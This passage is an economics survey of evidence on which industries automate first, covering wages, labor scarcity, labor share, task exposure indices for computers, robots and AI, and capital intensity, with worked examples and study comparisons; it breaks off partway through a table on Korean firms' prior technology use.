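Telephone operators once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the largest US firm for most of the twentieth century. Inventors developed mechanical switching, which connects calls without an operator, in the 1880s. AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s, and the whole process from invention to completion took nearly a century, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

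According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, independent telephone companies, mostly in small towns and rural areas, introduced automatic calling first. AT&T's Bell System did not open its first fully automatic office until December 1921, and it automated its first big-city exchange the following year. AT&T employed the most operators, so it should have automated early if payroll alone had set the order.

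The Bell System generally introduced automatic switching in larger cities first. Feigenbaum and Gross find that it was initially profitable only in larger markets, and that it spread as equipment became cheaper or local networks grew. Manual switching became harder as networks grew. A hundred telephones can form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 can form almost 50 million, and a call in a big city often needed operators at two exchanges. Labor was expensive in big cities partly because each call took more of it, which hourly wages would not show.

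AT&T was also slow because it had built most of its business around operators. It had to adapt its organization and the automatic equipment to each other before automation could work, while the small independents had less to rearrange. When tasks depend on each other in this way, comparing the price of one machine with the wages of the people it would replace is misleading.

Because cities adopted mechanical switching at different times, researchers can also study its effects on workers. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, find that it eliminated most operators' jobs but did not reduce the overall employment of later generations of young women, because clerical and service jobs grew. The operators who were already working did worse, and ten years later they were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. High labor costs may predict when an employer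 will adopt a machine, but these effects on workers would have been very hard to predict from the employer's accounts.

### When workers become scarce

Wages are an imperfect measure of labor scarcity because employers may buy machines before wages rise. A good example is the end of the bracero program, which had brought seasonal workers from Mexico to US farms. The government stopped the program at the end of 1964, hoping that farmers would hire more Americans and pay them better.

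Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had depended on braceros to different degrees. If farming methods had stayed the same, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers. The results rule out a rise as large as theory predicts and are consistent with no effect on farm wages or employment. Farmers adopted methods that needed less labor and changed which crops they grew. California's canning-tomato growers, for instance, switched almost completely to an already available mechanical harvester within about five years.

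A forecaster who waited for farm wages to rise would have missed this wave of automation, since the machines helped keep wages down. The number of workers an industry is about to lose can be a better early sign, but a forecaster can't tell from it whether employers will automate or produce less of what needs the most labor. That depends on whether a suitable machine exists, which often varied by crop.

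Labor shortages caused by ageing can be predicted much further ahead. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) compare how quickly countries' workforces are ageing with how many industrial robots they install. They measure ageing by the ratio of workers over about 55 to younger workers. Middle-aged workers do much of the manual work in factories, so their numbers matter most for robot adoption. Countries that aged faster adopted more robots, and differences in ageing account for over a third of the variation in adoption between countries.

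The correlation between ageing and robot use across countries could have other causes. Germany, Japan and South Korea have all been ageing quickly, but they also have large car or electronics industries, which use many robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also compare industries, and find that the link between ageing and robots is stronger in those that employ more middle-aged workers and in those where robots can do more of the work. Within the United States, areas that aged faster also had more businesses that install and program robots. These results make a scarcity of workers a more convincing explanation than the comparison of countries does alone. They also suggest that scarcity predicts automation best when combined with some measure of what the machines can do.

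### Personal computers

Personal computers seem to have spread in the opposite way. Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2010), in *Should the Personal Computer Be Considered a Technological Revolution?*, found that between 1980 and 2000, businesses adopted PCs fastest in US metropolitan areas where educated workers were plentiful and relatively cheap. The pay gap between educated and less educated workers then grew most in those areas.

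This makes sense if firms needed educated workers to get much out of a computer. Suppose a firm can do its work with a traditional method that relies mostly on less-educated staff, or with a computer-based method that relies mostly on graduates. If graduates earn only slightly more than other workers, the computer-based method is cheap. As more firms choose it, they compete for graduates and drive up their pay. Firms in a city where graduates were scarce and expensive would have kept the traditional method longer.

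Expensive labor can delay a technology that needs that labor. The spinning jenny also needed a spinner, but it took so much less of her time per pound of yarn that a high wage favored the machine. Computers replaced some clerical work and made other work more valuable, so the wages of the workers a technology replaces and the wages of those who use it both matter, and they can push in opposite directions. An industry's average wage combines the two, so an average of $40 an hour could mean that firms have expensive staff to replace or that they already employ the people who would use the technology well.

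The PC study also shows that wages measured after adoption can mislead. Cities with many computers in 2000 had a large graduate wage premium that year, but their premium had been low in 1980. A forecaster who saw only the 2000 data might have concluded that expensive graduates had led firms to buy computers.

### Labor's share before and after adoption

Labor's share of costs has been a much weaker predictor of automation than wages. In hand spinning, it was about 99% in both England and France because a wheel cost so little. Comparing labor's share in 1770 therefore would not have predicted that the English would buy many times more spinning jennies than the French. The two countries differed in how many days' wages a jenny cost.

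After English spinners adopted the jenny, labor's share of their costs fell to between 45% and 71% (see table), while it stayed at 99% for French spinners who kept their wheels. In accounts from 1790, most of the machines would therefore appear where labor's share was low. So a back-test needs labor's share from before adoption, but most studies of automated plants measure it afterwards.

*Automation, Labor Share, and Productivity* (Dinlersoz and Wolf, 2018) uses a Census Bureau survey of technology in US factories from the early 1990s. The more automated plants spent a smaller share on production workers and a larger share on capital. They employed relatively few production workers but paid them more. Labor's share also fell further at these plants over the long term. The later decline is consistent with automation lowering labor's share, but the low share at the time of the survey doesn't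 show what the plants looked like before they automated.

Studies that follow firms over time find the same fall in labor's share. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that 598 of 55,390 French manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. These adopters made up about 1% of firms but 20% of manufacturing employment. Employment rose at the adopters and fell at their competitors. Labor's share of value added still declined at the adopters because their output grew faster than their payroll.

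*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) comes closer to a fair test because it uses data on Spanish manufacturers from before they adopted robots, in a sample covering 1990 to 2016. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt robots, and firms with a more skilled workforce were less likely to. After adoption, output rose by 20–25% within four years and labor's share of costs fell by 5–7 percentage points, while employment rose by about 10%.

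Within an industry, early adopters of robots may well start out with smaller labor shares than their competitors. The Spanish pattern suggests that more productive firms are more likely to buy robots, and these firms tend to have lower labor shares. Labor's share of value added equals average pay divided by value added per worker. If two firms both pay $40,000 a worker, but one produces $100,000 of value added per worker and the other $60,000, labor's share is 40% at the first and 67% at the second. More productive firms usually pay somewhat better, which narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

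These plant and firm studies do not settle whether industries with larger labor shares automate before others. A restaurant chain and a steelmaker differ in far more ways than two steelmakers do, including how much of their work a machine can do. None of the studies ranks industries by labor share before adoption and checks the ranking against what happened later, so forecasters who rank industries this way can't cite them as support.

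### Why firms said they adopted

The Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey asked US firms directly about their reasons for automating. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyzes answers from more than 300,000 firms about their use of AI, robotics, specialized software, cloud computing and equipment that automates a single task. The survey covered 2016 to 2018, before chatbots became widespread, and few firms used AI or robots.

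Firms could give several reasons for adopting a technology, including automating tasks that employees had done, improving the quality or reliability of a process, replacing outdated methods, and offering a wider range of goods or services. Many adopters said they wanted to automate tasks, but firms also adopted for reasons that would not show up as wage savings. A manufacturer might buy a robot because it welds more consistently than a person, even if it saves no money on labor, and a cost-structure model leaves out that kind of purchase.

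Firms that had not adopted a technology most often said that it did not apply to their business. Some of them may never have looked into it, and a manager can call a technology inapplicable when it is really too expensive. Still, the answers suggest that many firms never compared the price of a machine with the wages it would save.

Adopters had about 11% higher labor productivity and smaller labor shares than other firms. As in the US factory survey, these figures come from firms that had already adopted, so they can't show which firms would adopt first. Most firms reported little or no change in their number of employees, though many said they now needed more skilled workers.

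The historical evidence supports using wages to rank industries if the forecaster compares wages with the price of a machine that does the same work and adjusts for worker productivity. An expected shortage of workers can also help predict automation, even where wages have not changed, as long as the technology replaces those workers rather than depending on them. Labor's share is better used to estimate how much an industry would gain from automating, since the evidence gives little reason to think it determines which industries automate first.

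## Task exposure indices and their record with computers and robots

High wages lead to automation only where a machine can do the work, so forecasters also need a measure of what machines can do. Economists have built task exposure indices for computers, software, robots and AI, and several are now old enough to back-test.

### Building an index

To build an exposure index, researchers list the tasks in each occupation, score each task and average the scores. In a common scheme for AI, a task scores 1 if a chatbot could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality, 0.5 if the chatbot would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The table shows scores for two jobs in an invented medical clinic.

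| Occupation | Task | Share of time | Score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Typing letters and records | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Secretary | Booking appointments | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Secretary | Receiving patients | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor | Writing notes | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Doctor | Reviewing test results | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Doctor | Examining and treating patients | 70% | 0 | 0 |

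When tasks are weighted by time, the secretary scores 0.6 and the doctor 0.2. A simple average would give both 0.5, because it counts the doctor's writing notes as heavily as treating patients.

Good data on how workers divide their time are scarce. O\*NET surveys record how often workers do a task, but not how long it takes. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, convert those frequencies into estimated shares of working time. They note that other researchers either only distinguish core tasks from supplemental ones or ask Claude to guess how long each task takes.

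The next step is to average the scores of the occupations in each industry. Suppose the clinic employs ten secretaries at $40,000 a year and ten doctors at $200,000. Its exposure is 0.40 weighted by employment but 0.27 weighted by wages, because the doctors receive five-sixths of the pay. Suppose also that a property management company employs 20 cleaners at $30,000, who score 0, and ten accountants at $80,000, who score 0.6. Its exposure is 0.20 weighted by employment and 0.34 weighted by wages. The clinic is therefore twice as exposed as the property company under employment weights, but less exposed under wage weights.

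Employment weights make sense for estimating how many people AI might affect, but a cost-structure model needs wage weights, and mixing the two can cause large errors. Multiplying the clinic's employment-weighted score by its $2.4 million payroll gives an exposed wage bill of $960,000, when the true figure is $640,000. For the property company, the same calculation gives $280,000 instead of $480,000.

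### Where the scores come from

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane scored work by how routine it was. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line was one such task. They classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a check as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules. Computers can now do both because programmers no longer have to write the rules by hand.

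The best-known forecast of this kind is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They met with machine learning researchers at Oxford and labeled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about as either fully automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm to predict these labels from nine O\*NET ratings that describe three obstacles to automation: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. They used it to score 702 occupations. The algorithm combined each occupation's ratings into a number f and converted it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−f), so an f of 0 means 50% and an f of 2 means 88%. Frey and Osborne classified occupations at 70% or more as high-risk, and these employed 47% of US workers.

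The economist Michael Webb (2019) measured exposure by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, rather than by asking experts. An occupation counts as more exposed if more patents describe tasks its workers do. The same procedure works for robots, software and AI, which makes the three easy to compare. But inventors patent many things that never work well enough to sell.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans matched AI to abilities instead of tasks. They started with a list of things AI researchers were trying to get computers to do, compiled by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. People then rated how closely each one related to the human abilities in O\*NET. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, apply the method to robots. They had a language model rate 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects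 and planning routes, against 52 abilities. An occupation's raw score is

Σ (R × importance × level) ÷ Σ (importance × level)

where R is how closely an ability relates to all the robot capabilities combined, and O\*NET rates how important the ability is in the occupation and what level of it the work requires. Pile-driver operators score highest. Telemarketers come 772nd out of 774, although Frey and Osborne gave them a 99% chance of automation, so an index for one technology can be useless for another.

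The two indices also use the O\*NET level ratings in opposite ways. On the manual dexterity scale, packing oranges quickly rates medium and open-heart surgery rates high. Frey and Osborne treat dexterity as an obstacle to automation, so needing more of it should make an occupation safer. In the robotics index, needing more dexterity makes an occupation more exposed, because dexterity is closely related to what robot builders are working on. A high score in that index therefore means robotics research is relevant to the work, even if no robot can do it yet.

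The 1, 0.5 and 0 scores in the clinic example follow Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had people and the language model GPT-4 rate O\*NET tasks in 2023. Their index is the usual benchmark for exposure to generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used Felten's scores, and later Eloundou's, to identify occupations whose employment AI was likely to affect, so its job projections are not an independent check on either index. The exposure categories the bureau published in August 2026 also draw partly on such measures.

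### Computers, software and robots

Routine-task scores have done fairly well. Autor and colleagues modeled an industry's output as

(R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

where R is routine labor, C is computer capital and N is nonroutine labor. Since R and C are simply added together, firms will not pay more for a unit of routine work than a computer would charge for it, in effect, and a fall in computer prices pulls that wage down. Cheaper computers also make nonroutine workers more productive. The model predicts that industries with more routine work (a smaller β) will invest more in computers as prices fall.

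In the United States, industries that had used more routine labor in 1960 took up computers faster in the 1980s and 1990s. From the 1970s on, the shift from routine to nonroutine work was concentrated in the industries that were computerizing rapidly. Autor and colleagues found that the same industries had shown only a small and statistically insignificant shift in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. This makes it less likely that these industries were already changing differently from others for some unrelated reason.

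Much of this change would not show up in counts of jobs by occupation. Autor and colleagues estimate that changes in tasks explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. For example, secretaries kept their job title when they stopped retyping drafts and started organizing events. An index that still uses the old task list will therefore score the job as it used to be.

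*Robots at Work*, by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, is the closest thing to an industry-level back-test for robots. They calculated the share of each industry's working hours in 1980 that went to occupations robots could later replace, such as welding and painting. Across 17 countries, industries with a larger share generally increased their use of robots more between 1993 and 2007, so the measure predicted adoption. It did not predict overall job losses, because the robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

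Graetz and Michaels used data on working hours from before most robots arrived, but they listed the replaceable occupations with hindsight, and nobody in 1980 knew exactly which jobs robots would be able to do. Their result is therefore good evidence that exposure matters for adoption, but weaker evidence that a forecaster can measure exposure in advance. A forecaster today has to guess which tasks AI will do well in ten years, which is probably harder than identifying what robots could already do.

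Webb found that employment and wages later fell in occupations that his patent measure identified as highly exposed to robots or software. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) also compares patents with job tasks, but it separates labor-saving technologies from those that augment labor and follows individual workers in US administrative data. Exposure to labor-saving technologies lowered workers' earnings in both white-collar and blue-collar jobs. Where technologies augmented labor, the total wage bill of the affected groups rose, mainly because employment grew. Most AI exposure indices combine the two kinds of technology, so they will tend to predict both outcomes poorly.

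### Frey and Osborne's list against actual employment

Frey and Osborne's scores have a much worse record. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared them with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7% in the high-risk occupations and 11% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The full probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk label, but explained only 2.4% of its variation between occupations.

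Coelli and Borland then sorted occupations into four groups, by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual or cognitive. The groups alone explained 8.2% of the variation, and adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised this only to 8.4%. Most of the difference between the groups came from routine cognitive jobs, in offices and sales, which grew by about 1% while the other three groups grew by 11–12%. A forecaster in 2013 would have done better to use the idea of routine work, which was already ten years old, than Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

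Other checks cover longer or later periods:

- ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) found a correlation of 0.26 between predicted risk and actual job loss from 2013 to 2021, which means that the scores explained about 7% of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, who were near the top of the risk list, grew by 16.4%.
- Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, looked at 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better than either.

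Broady and colleagues' high-risk average depends heavily on fashion and other models, whose employment rose by 131%. Employment in the other 35 high-risk occupations fell by about 6% on average, the same as in the moderate group. The 70 occupations are also an odd sample, because the researchers chose them for having extremely high or low scores on a separate measure of AI use. The risk scores did identify some of the steepest declines, such as the 51% fall for telemarketers and the 47% fall for switchboard operators, but a forecaster could have predicted those from the routine-task scores too.

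One defense of Frey and Osborne is that they estimated what technology could replace within a decade or two, not what firms would replace or how employment would change. Coelli and Borland accept this and test only whether the scores help explain which occupations grew more slowly. That seems a fair test, although five years is a short period. Rising demand can also outweigh technology's effect on employment. Personal care aides were supposedly at high risk, but their number nearly doubled in five years, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

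The method has problems that more time would not fix. The experts labeled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, even though the occupation's task list in O\*NET includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's performance. Frey and Osborne point out that their algorithm reproduced the labels accurately, with a score of 0.89 on a test where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. But this only shows that the experts' opinions were consistent with the nine ratings, not that they were right.

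The algorithm's results also sometimes contradicted the experts' labels. According to American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, the experts labeled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the algorithm gave them a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne expected the O\*NET ratings to correct some labeling mistakes, so this could be a correction. But the experts had labeled only the occupations they were most sure of, so either they were overconfident or the algorithm was wrong. Coelli and Borland also found that occupations requiring more manual dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, the opposite of what Frey and Osborne's theory implies.

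The 47% figure also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, 64% of workers are in occupations with at least a 50% probability of automation, and 31% are in occupations with at least a 90% probability.

### Raters agree more on order than on level

Newer indices have a similar problem with levels. Mouchel and colleagues had seven language models rate all 18,796 combinations of occupation and task in O\*NET, using the same basic scheme as Eloundou. The highest average score from any model was 80% above the lowest. The number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million when the models were also given news articles, research abstracts and workplace information, and had to identify which part of each task took the most time.

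The order of occupations changed much less. Mouchel and colleagues also made a version of their index that gives more weight to the models whose ratings best match what people use Claude for. Its rank correlation with Eloundou's index is about 0.92, although its average score is about a quarter lower. A forecaster who only wants to know whether paralegals are more exposed than roofers can therefore use almost any of these indices. But some occupations still move a long way, with court reporters falling from 0.96 in Eloundou's index to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86.

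The most important choice is how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with additional software or the ability to interpret images. Eloundou's index gives such tasks half credit. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 when these tasks get no credit, half credit or full credit.

| Credit for these tasks | Eloundou's GPT-4 ratings | Seven models, equal weights | Seven models, weighted to match Claude use |
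|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

In the clinic example, the secretary's score would be 0.4 if tasks that need extra software got no credit and 0.8 if they got full credit, so the weight alone would decide whether the secretary counts as exposed. Mouchel and colleagues regard the weight as a judgment about the index's purpose that evidence cannot settle. That seems right for deciding who should get retraining, but the right weight for forecasting adoption over the next three years depends on how soon someone will build the software, which evidence can help estimate. The weight can also change the order of the scores, since the rank correlation between Eloundou's index and the version weighted to match Claude use falls to 0.54 when these tasks get no credit.

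A drawback of weighting the models to match Claude use is that it shifts exposure toward well-paid office work, which Claude's users do a lot of. In Eloundou's index, the best-paid fifth of workers are 2.8 times as exposed as the worst-paid fifth. In the seven-model index, the ratio is 3.9 with equal weights and 4.9 with the Claude weighting. Because an exposed wage bill multiplies exposure by pay, the Claude weighting would move industries with many highly paid professionals up a cost-structure ranking. None of the seven models is as capable as the leading AI systems they were used to assess, and there are no independent human ratings to check which version is most accurate.

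The Bureau of Labor Statistics partly avoids the problem by publishing only relative categories. TechInformed reported that these show where AI can assist with or complete more tasks than in other occupations. Sartor and colleagues similarly set the average occupation's score to zero. Both methods can rank occupations, but neither gives the share of payroll that a cost-structure model needs, because an above-average score could mean that robots can do a tenth of the work or nine-tenths of it.

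### The missing price

None of these scores includes prices, so a task scores the same whether the worker doing it earns $12 or $60 an hour, even though automating it may be profitable only at the higher wage. Sartor and colleagues describe their index as an upper bound on what robots could affect, partly because it leaves out cost, safety rules and whether current robots can do the work.

International comparisons suggest that a fixed exposure score can miss the effect of local economic conditions. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model judge whether automating each of 18,797 tasks was feasible under the economic conditions of each of 124 countries. In low-income countries, 43% of all tasks counted as exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries. Occupation rankings also differed from the US ranking,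 with a typical correlation of 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones.

Garg and colleagues then used a World Bank survey to test whether the local scores helped predict how advanced firms' technology was. They left out one country at a time and predicted its firms' technology from the other countries' data. The local scores predicted better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries, with errors 12.6% smaller overall. In a separate comparison, countries with more exposed physical tasks in manufacturing also used more industrial robots.

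These results support adding economic conditions to exposure scores, but they don't isolate the effect of wages. Low-income countries also have fewer machines, digital records and internet connections, and the language model's scores reflect all of these differences. The model's training data may also have included information about which countries already use a lot of technology, in which case some of the improvement would come from that information rather than from assessing the tasks.

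## Capital intensity and earlier technology investment

Exposure scores also leave out what a firm already owns. An industry that has spent heavily on equipment or software may find it easy to automate further, or it may have little reason to replace equipment that still works. Capital intensity can point to early or late automation, depending on what kind of capital an industry has and what kind of machine it might buy.

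### Old equipment and new machines

Tangible capital makes automation easier when a new machine can build on what a firm already has. A car plant with an assembly line has a power supply, parts that arrive in the same position every time, and engineers who can install and repair a robot. It also has experience financing equipment and makes enough cars to spread the cost. A building contractor who moves to a new site every few months has few of these advantages.

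Existing equipment delays automation when the new machine would replace it. The firm has already paid for the old machine, so it compares the cost of running that machine with the full cost of the new one. If the old machine has no resale value, replacing it pays when

running cost of old machine > running cost of new machine + (interest rate + depreciation rate) × price of new machine

Suppose a factory spends $50,000 a year running an old machine, including its operators' wages. A new one would cost $100,000 to buy and $30,000 a year to run. With interest at 10% and depreciation at 20%, the new machine would cost $60,000 a year in total, so the factory keeps the old one. A company building its first factory has to pay for either machine. If the old type sells for $80,000, it would cost $74,000 a year at the same rates, so the company buys the new type. At the same wages and prices, only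 the company that starts without equipment automates.

Economists call this a vintage effect because it depends on when a firm bought its capital. The older factory will switch once repairs push its running cost above $60,000. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster needs to know how old an industry's equipment is and how fast the industry is building new plants, which capital per worker doesn't show.

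Subscription software needs little capital up front, so tangible capital should matter less for its adoption. The age of a firm's existing technology can still matter if an AI system can't connect to the firm's old record-keeping software. Subscriptions also distort measures of capital intensity, because the fees count as purchased services rather than capital. A firm that closes its server room and rents cloud computing looks less capital-intensive, even though it may be better prepared to use AI.

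### Factory electrification

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how, between 1880 and 1930, manufacturers switched to electric motors that drove individual machines. The switch saved energy, but Devine considers the gain in output from the same capital and labor more important.

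US factories were slow to adopt electric motors. The economist Paul David wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors made up less than 5% of the factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, although the first central power stations had opened in the early 1880s. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. David attributed the delay largely to steam- and water-powered factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing.

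Many owners compromised by using one electric motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. They could keep their belts and buildings, but they gave up much of the benefit. With a motor on every machine, a factory no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so its owner could put up a lighter, single-story building and arrange the machines in the order of the work. That usually required a new plant. The industries best placed to build one were growing quickly, and David's examples include tobacco, transportation equipment and electrical machinery. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a commentary on David's work, points out that businesses and workers also had to learn how to use the technology.

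A forecaster in 1900 trying to predict which industries would electrify first would probably have done better to look at how fast they were growing than at how much equipment they owned. Electrification is an imperfect precedent for automation, though, because electric motors mainly replaced other power equipment rather than workers. It is better evidence of how slowly firms give up old capital than of what makes them replace labor.

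### Industrial robots

Factories more often add robots to a production line than replace the line with robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), an industry association, factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5 million. A few industries buy a large share of these robots. In the United States, the automotive industry installed 13,500 of the 38,000 robots installed in 2025, or 36%, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). IFR reports that the electrical and electronics, metal and machinery, and food industries each installed about 3,000.

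Electronics manufacturers have become the world's biggest buyers of industrial robots. AgriTechTomorrow's *Industrial robotics in 2025* (2025) puts their installations at 128,899 in a year, a little under a quarter of the total, and calls electronics the most automated sector. The figure doesn't show that, because it counts new robots rather than robots per worker.

The early automation of car making and electronics may reflect their tasks as well as their large amounts of equipment. Both industries have many tasks that suit robots, such as making the same weld on thousands of identical car bodies. A power station has far more capital per worker than a car plant but little work for a robot arm. Graetz and Michaels found that industries with more replaceable tasks adopted robots faster, which suggests that tasks matter at least as much as capital. Today's capital figures are also not a fair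 test of whether industries with more equipment automate first, because they include the robots themselves.

The pattern of adoption across industries can change as robots improve. US food manufacturers installed 30% more robots in 2025 than the year before, an increase that IFR's president links to growing demand for flexible automation. Food products vary more in shape than car parts do, and a robot that can handle them depends less on the rigid production lines that gave car makers their advantage.

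### Early AI use and cloud computing

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) provides the best sector-level evidence on how earlier investment relates to AI use. The share of US firms that used AI in 2017 ranged from 1.5% in agriculture to 7.1% in information, which includes software and telecommunications. Across 19 private sectors, that share has a correlation of 0.89 with the share of firms using AI in 2025–26, so it explains about 79% of the variation. The correlation is surprisingly strong given that the 2017 figures predate chatbots by five years, although a few extreme sectors could account for much of it.

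The relationship is much weaker when measured by employment instead of by number of firms. The share of employees who worked at AI-using firms in 2017 has a correlation of 0.32 with later adoption, which explains about 10% of the variation. Gan attributes the weaker correlation to a few large firms in retail, transportation and manufacturing. The employment measure also has a correlation of 0.79 with robot use, so it may reflect how much physical automation large companies had more than how ready a sector was for AI software.

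It is also unclear whether experience with AI led to the later adoption. Sectors where more firms used AI in 2017 also tended to have more firms using cloud computing (a correlation of 0.92) and specialized software (0.90). Firms in these sectors may have adopted more AI later because they had learned from their first attempts, because their records were already in a form that AI systems could use, or because they do more of the office work that suits all three technologies.

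A regression can do little to separate these explanations. Cloud use and early AI use have a correlation of 0.92, so cloud use accounts for 85% of the variation in early AI use, leaving only 15% for estimating the separate effect of AI experience. Including both makes the margin of error for each about two and a half times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, and 19 sectors are too few to make up for that. Gan had the same problem when testing whether sectors with more AI lost certain jobs faster. The estimated effect of AI changed sign once Gan included software and cloud use.

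A forecaster who only wants to rank sectors over the next few years can rely on early AI use without knowing why it predicts later adoption. The reason matters more when a sector changes the technology it invests in. If early adopters are ahead because of cloud computing, construction firms that move their records online should start to catch up, but if they are ahead because of their experience with AI, those firms will still be years behind.

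The pattern also seems weaker for narrower industries. For 198 industries, Gan calculated the share of employees who worked in AI-specialist occupations, such as statistician and computer scientist, in 2016. This share correlates at 0.57 with AI use in 2025–26 across 45 industry groups, but at only 0.21 when comparing industries within the same sector. Part of the weakness comes from the data, since official statistics suppress small numbers and the share appears as zero in 158 of the 198 industries. Still, early AI use is much better evidence that information firms will be ahead of construction firms than that one branch of manufacturing will be ahead of another.

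### The same industry in different countries

*Artificial Intelligence: what drives adoption in EU countries?* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026) compares 24 industries in 15 EU countries, using surveys from 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One of its measures, extensive adoption, is the share of firms that use at least three kinds of AI. This share rose from around 3% in 2021 to about 15% in 2025.

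The regressions control for whatever an industry has in common across countries, whatever a country has in common across industries, and changes that affect everyone in a given year. They show, for example, whether Danish chemical makers use more AI than one would expect from Danish firms in general and from chemical makers elsewhere, and what else is unusual about them. Most of the possible causes are measured before 2021, which makes it less likely that AI adoption produced them.

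Extensive adoption was most clearly linked to skills and management. It was about 0.2 standard deviations higher where information technology training and expertise were one standard deviation higher. The corresponding figure for organizational capital, which mostly reflects investment in managers' skills, was 0.18 for the whole period and 0.47 in 2025 alone. Internet access, fast broadband and company websites made no clear difference, perhaps because most firms already had what they needed.

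Industries with high staff turnover adopted less AI in countries with strict rules on hiring and dismissal. This fits the adoption condition, because hours that AI saves are worth less to a firm that can't cut them from its payroll. Adoption also tended to be lower where regulation limited competition among suppliers of energy, communications and business services, although this result is weaker. Strict regulation of digital markets was also associated with lower adoption, but the researchers treat this result as tentative because countries differed little on that measure.

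The surveys also asked firms what kept them from using AI. Cette and colleagues group four of the answers as "mismatch" obstacles: a lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment or software, and AI not being useful to the business. In 2021–2024, adoption was lower where more firms complained about costs or about legal, ethical and privacy issues, while mismatch had no clear effect. In 2025, mismatch was the only obstacle with a clear effect. Some mismatch complaints are really about cost, since a firm can pay to clean up its data or replace old software. Firms may also notice that they lack expertise only after they start trying to use AI, so adoption could cause some of these complaints.

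This study is quite a limited test of capital intensity. Its main capital measures cover organization, training, and research and development. The researchers add information technology capital only as a check, which doesn't change their main results, and the main analysis has no measure of machinery and buildings. They use labor's share of output only as an alternative way to estimate how much dismissal rules affect an industry. More fundamentally, the regressions remove the average differences between industries, so they can show which version of an industry is ahead in adopting AI, but not whether capital-intensive industries adopt it before others.

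### What firms had before they adopted AI

Firm-level studies also find that intangible capital predicts AI adoption. Cho, DeStefano and colleagues followed 11,063 South Korean firms from 2017 to 2018 in *What determines AI adoption?*, as the share using AI rose from 1.4% to 2.7%. Firms were more likely to adopt AI if they were large or if intangible assets made up more of their total assets. Because this second measure is a share, owning more buildings or machines lowers a firm's score even if its intangible assets stay the same. The result therefore doesn't show whether physical assets themselves help or hinder adoption.

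The Korean adoption rates by industry allow a rough check of whether tangible capital predicts AI use. In 2018, none of the surveyed firms in mining, water supply or real estate used AI, even though all three industries depend on expensive physical assets. But 3.2% of electricity and gas suppliers did, slightly above the average for all firms. Tangible capital alone would not have ranked these industries correctly.

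Cho and colleagues also checked whether firms adopted other digital technologies before AI or at the same time. The table shows how much more likely firms with each technology were to adopt AI than similar firms without it.

| Technology | Already in use in 2017 | Adopted in 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 0.1 points (not significant) | 5.8 points |
| Analysis of very large data sets | 2.1 points (not significant) | 23.2 points |
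| Internet-connected sensors and devices | 5.1 points | 8.9 points |

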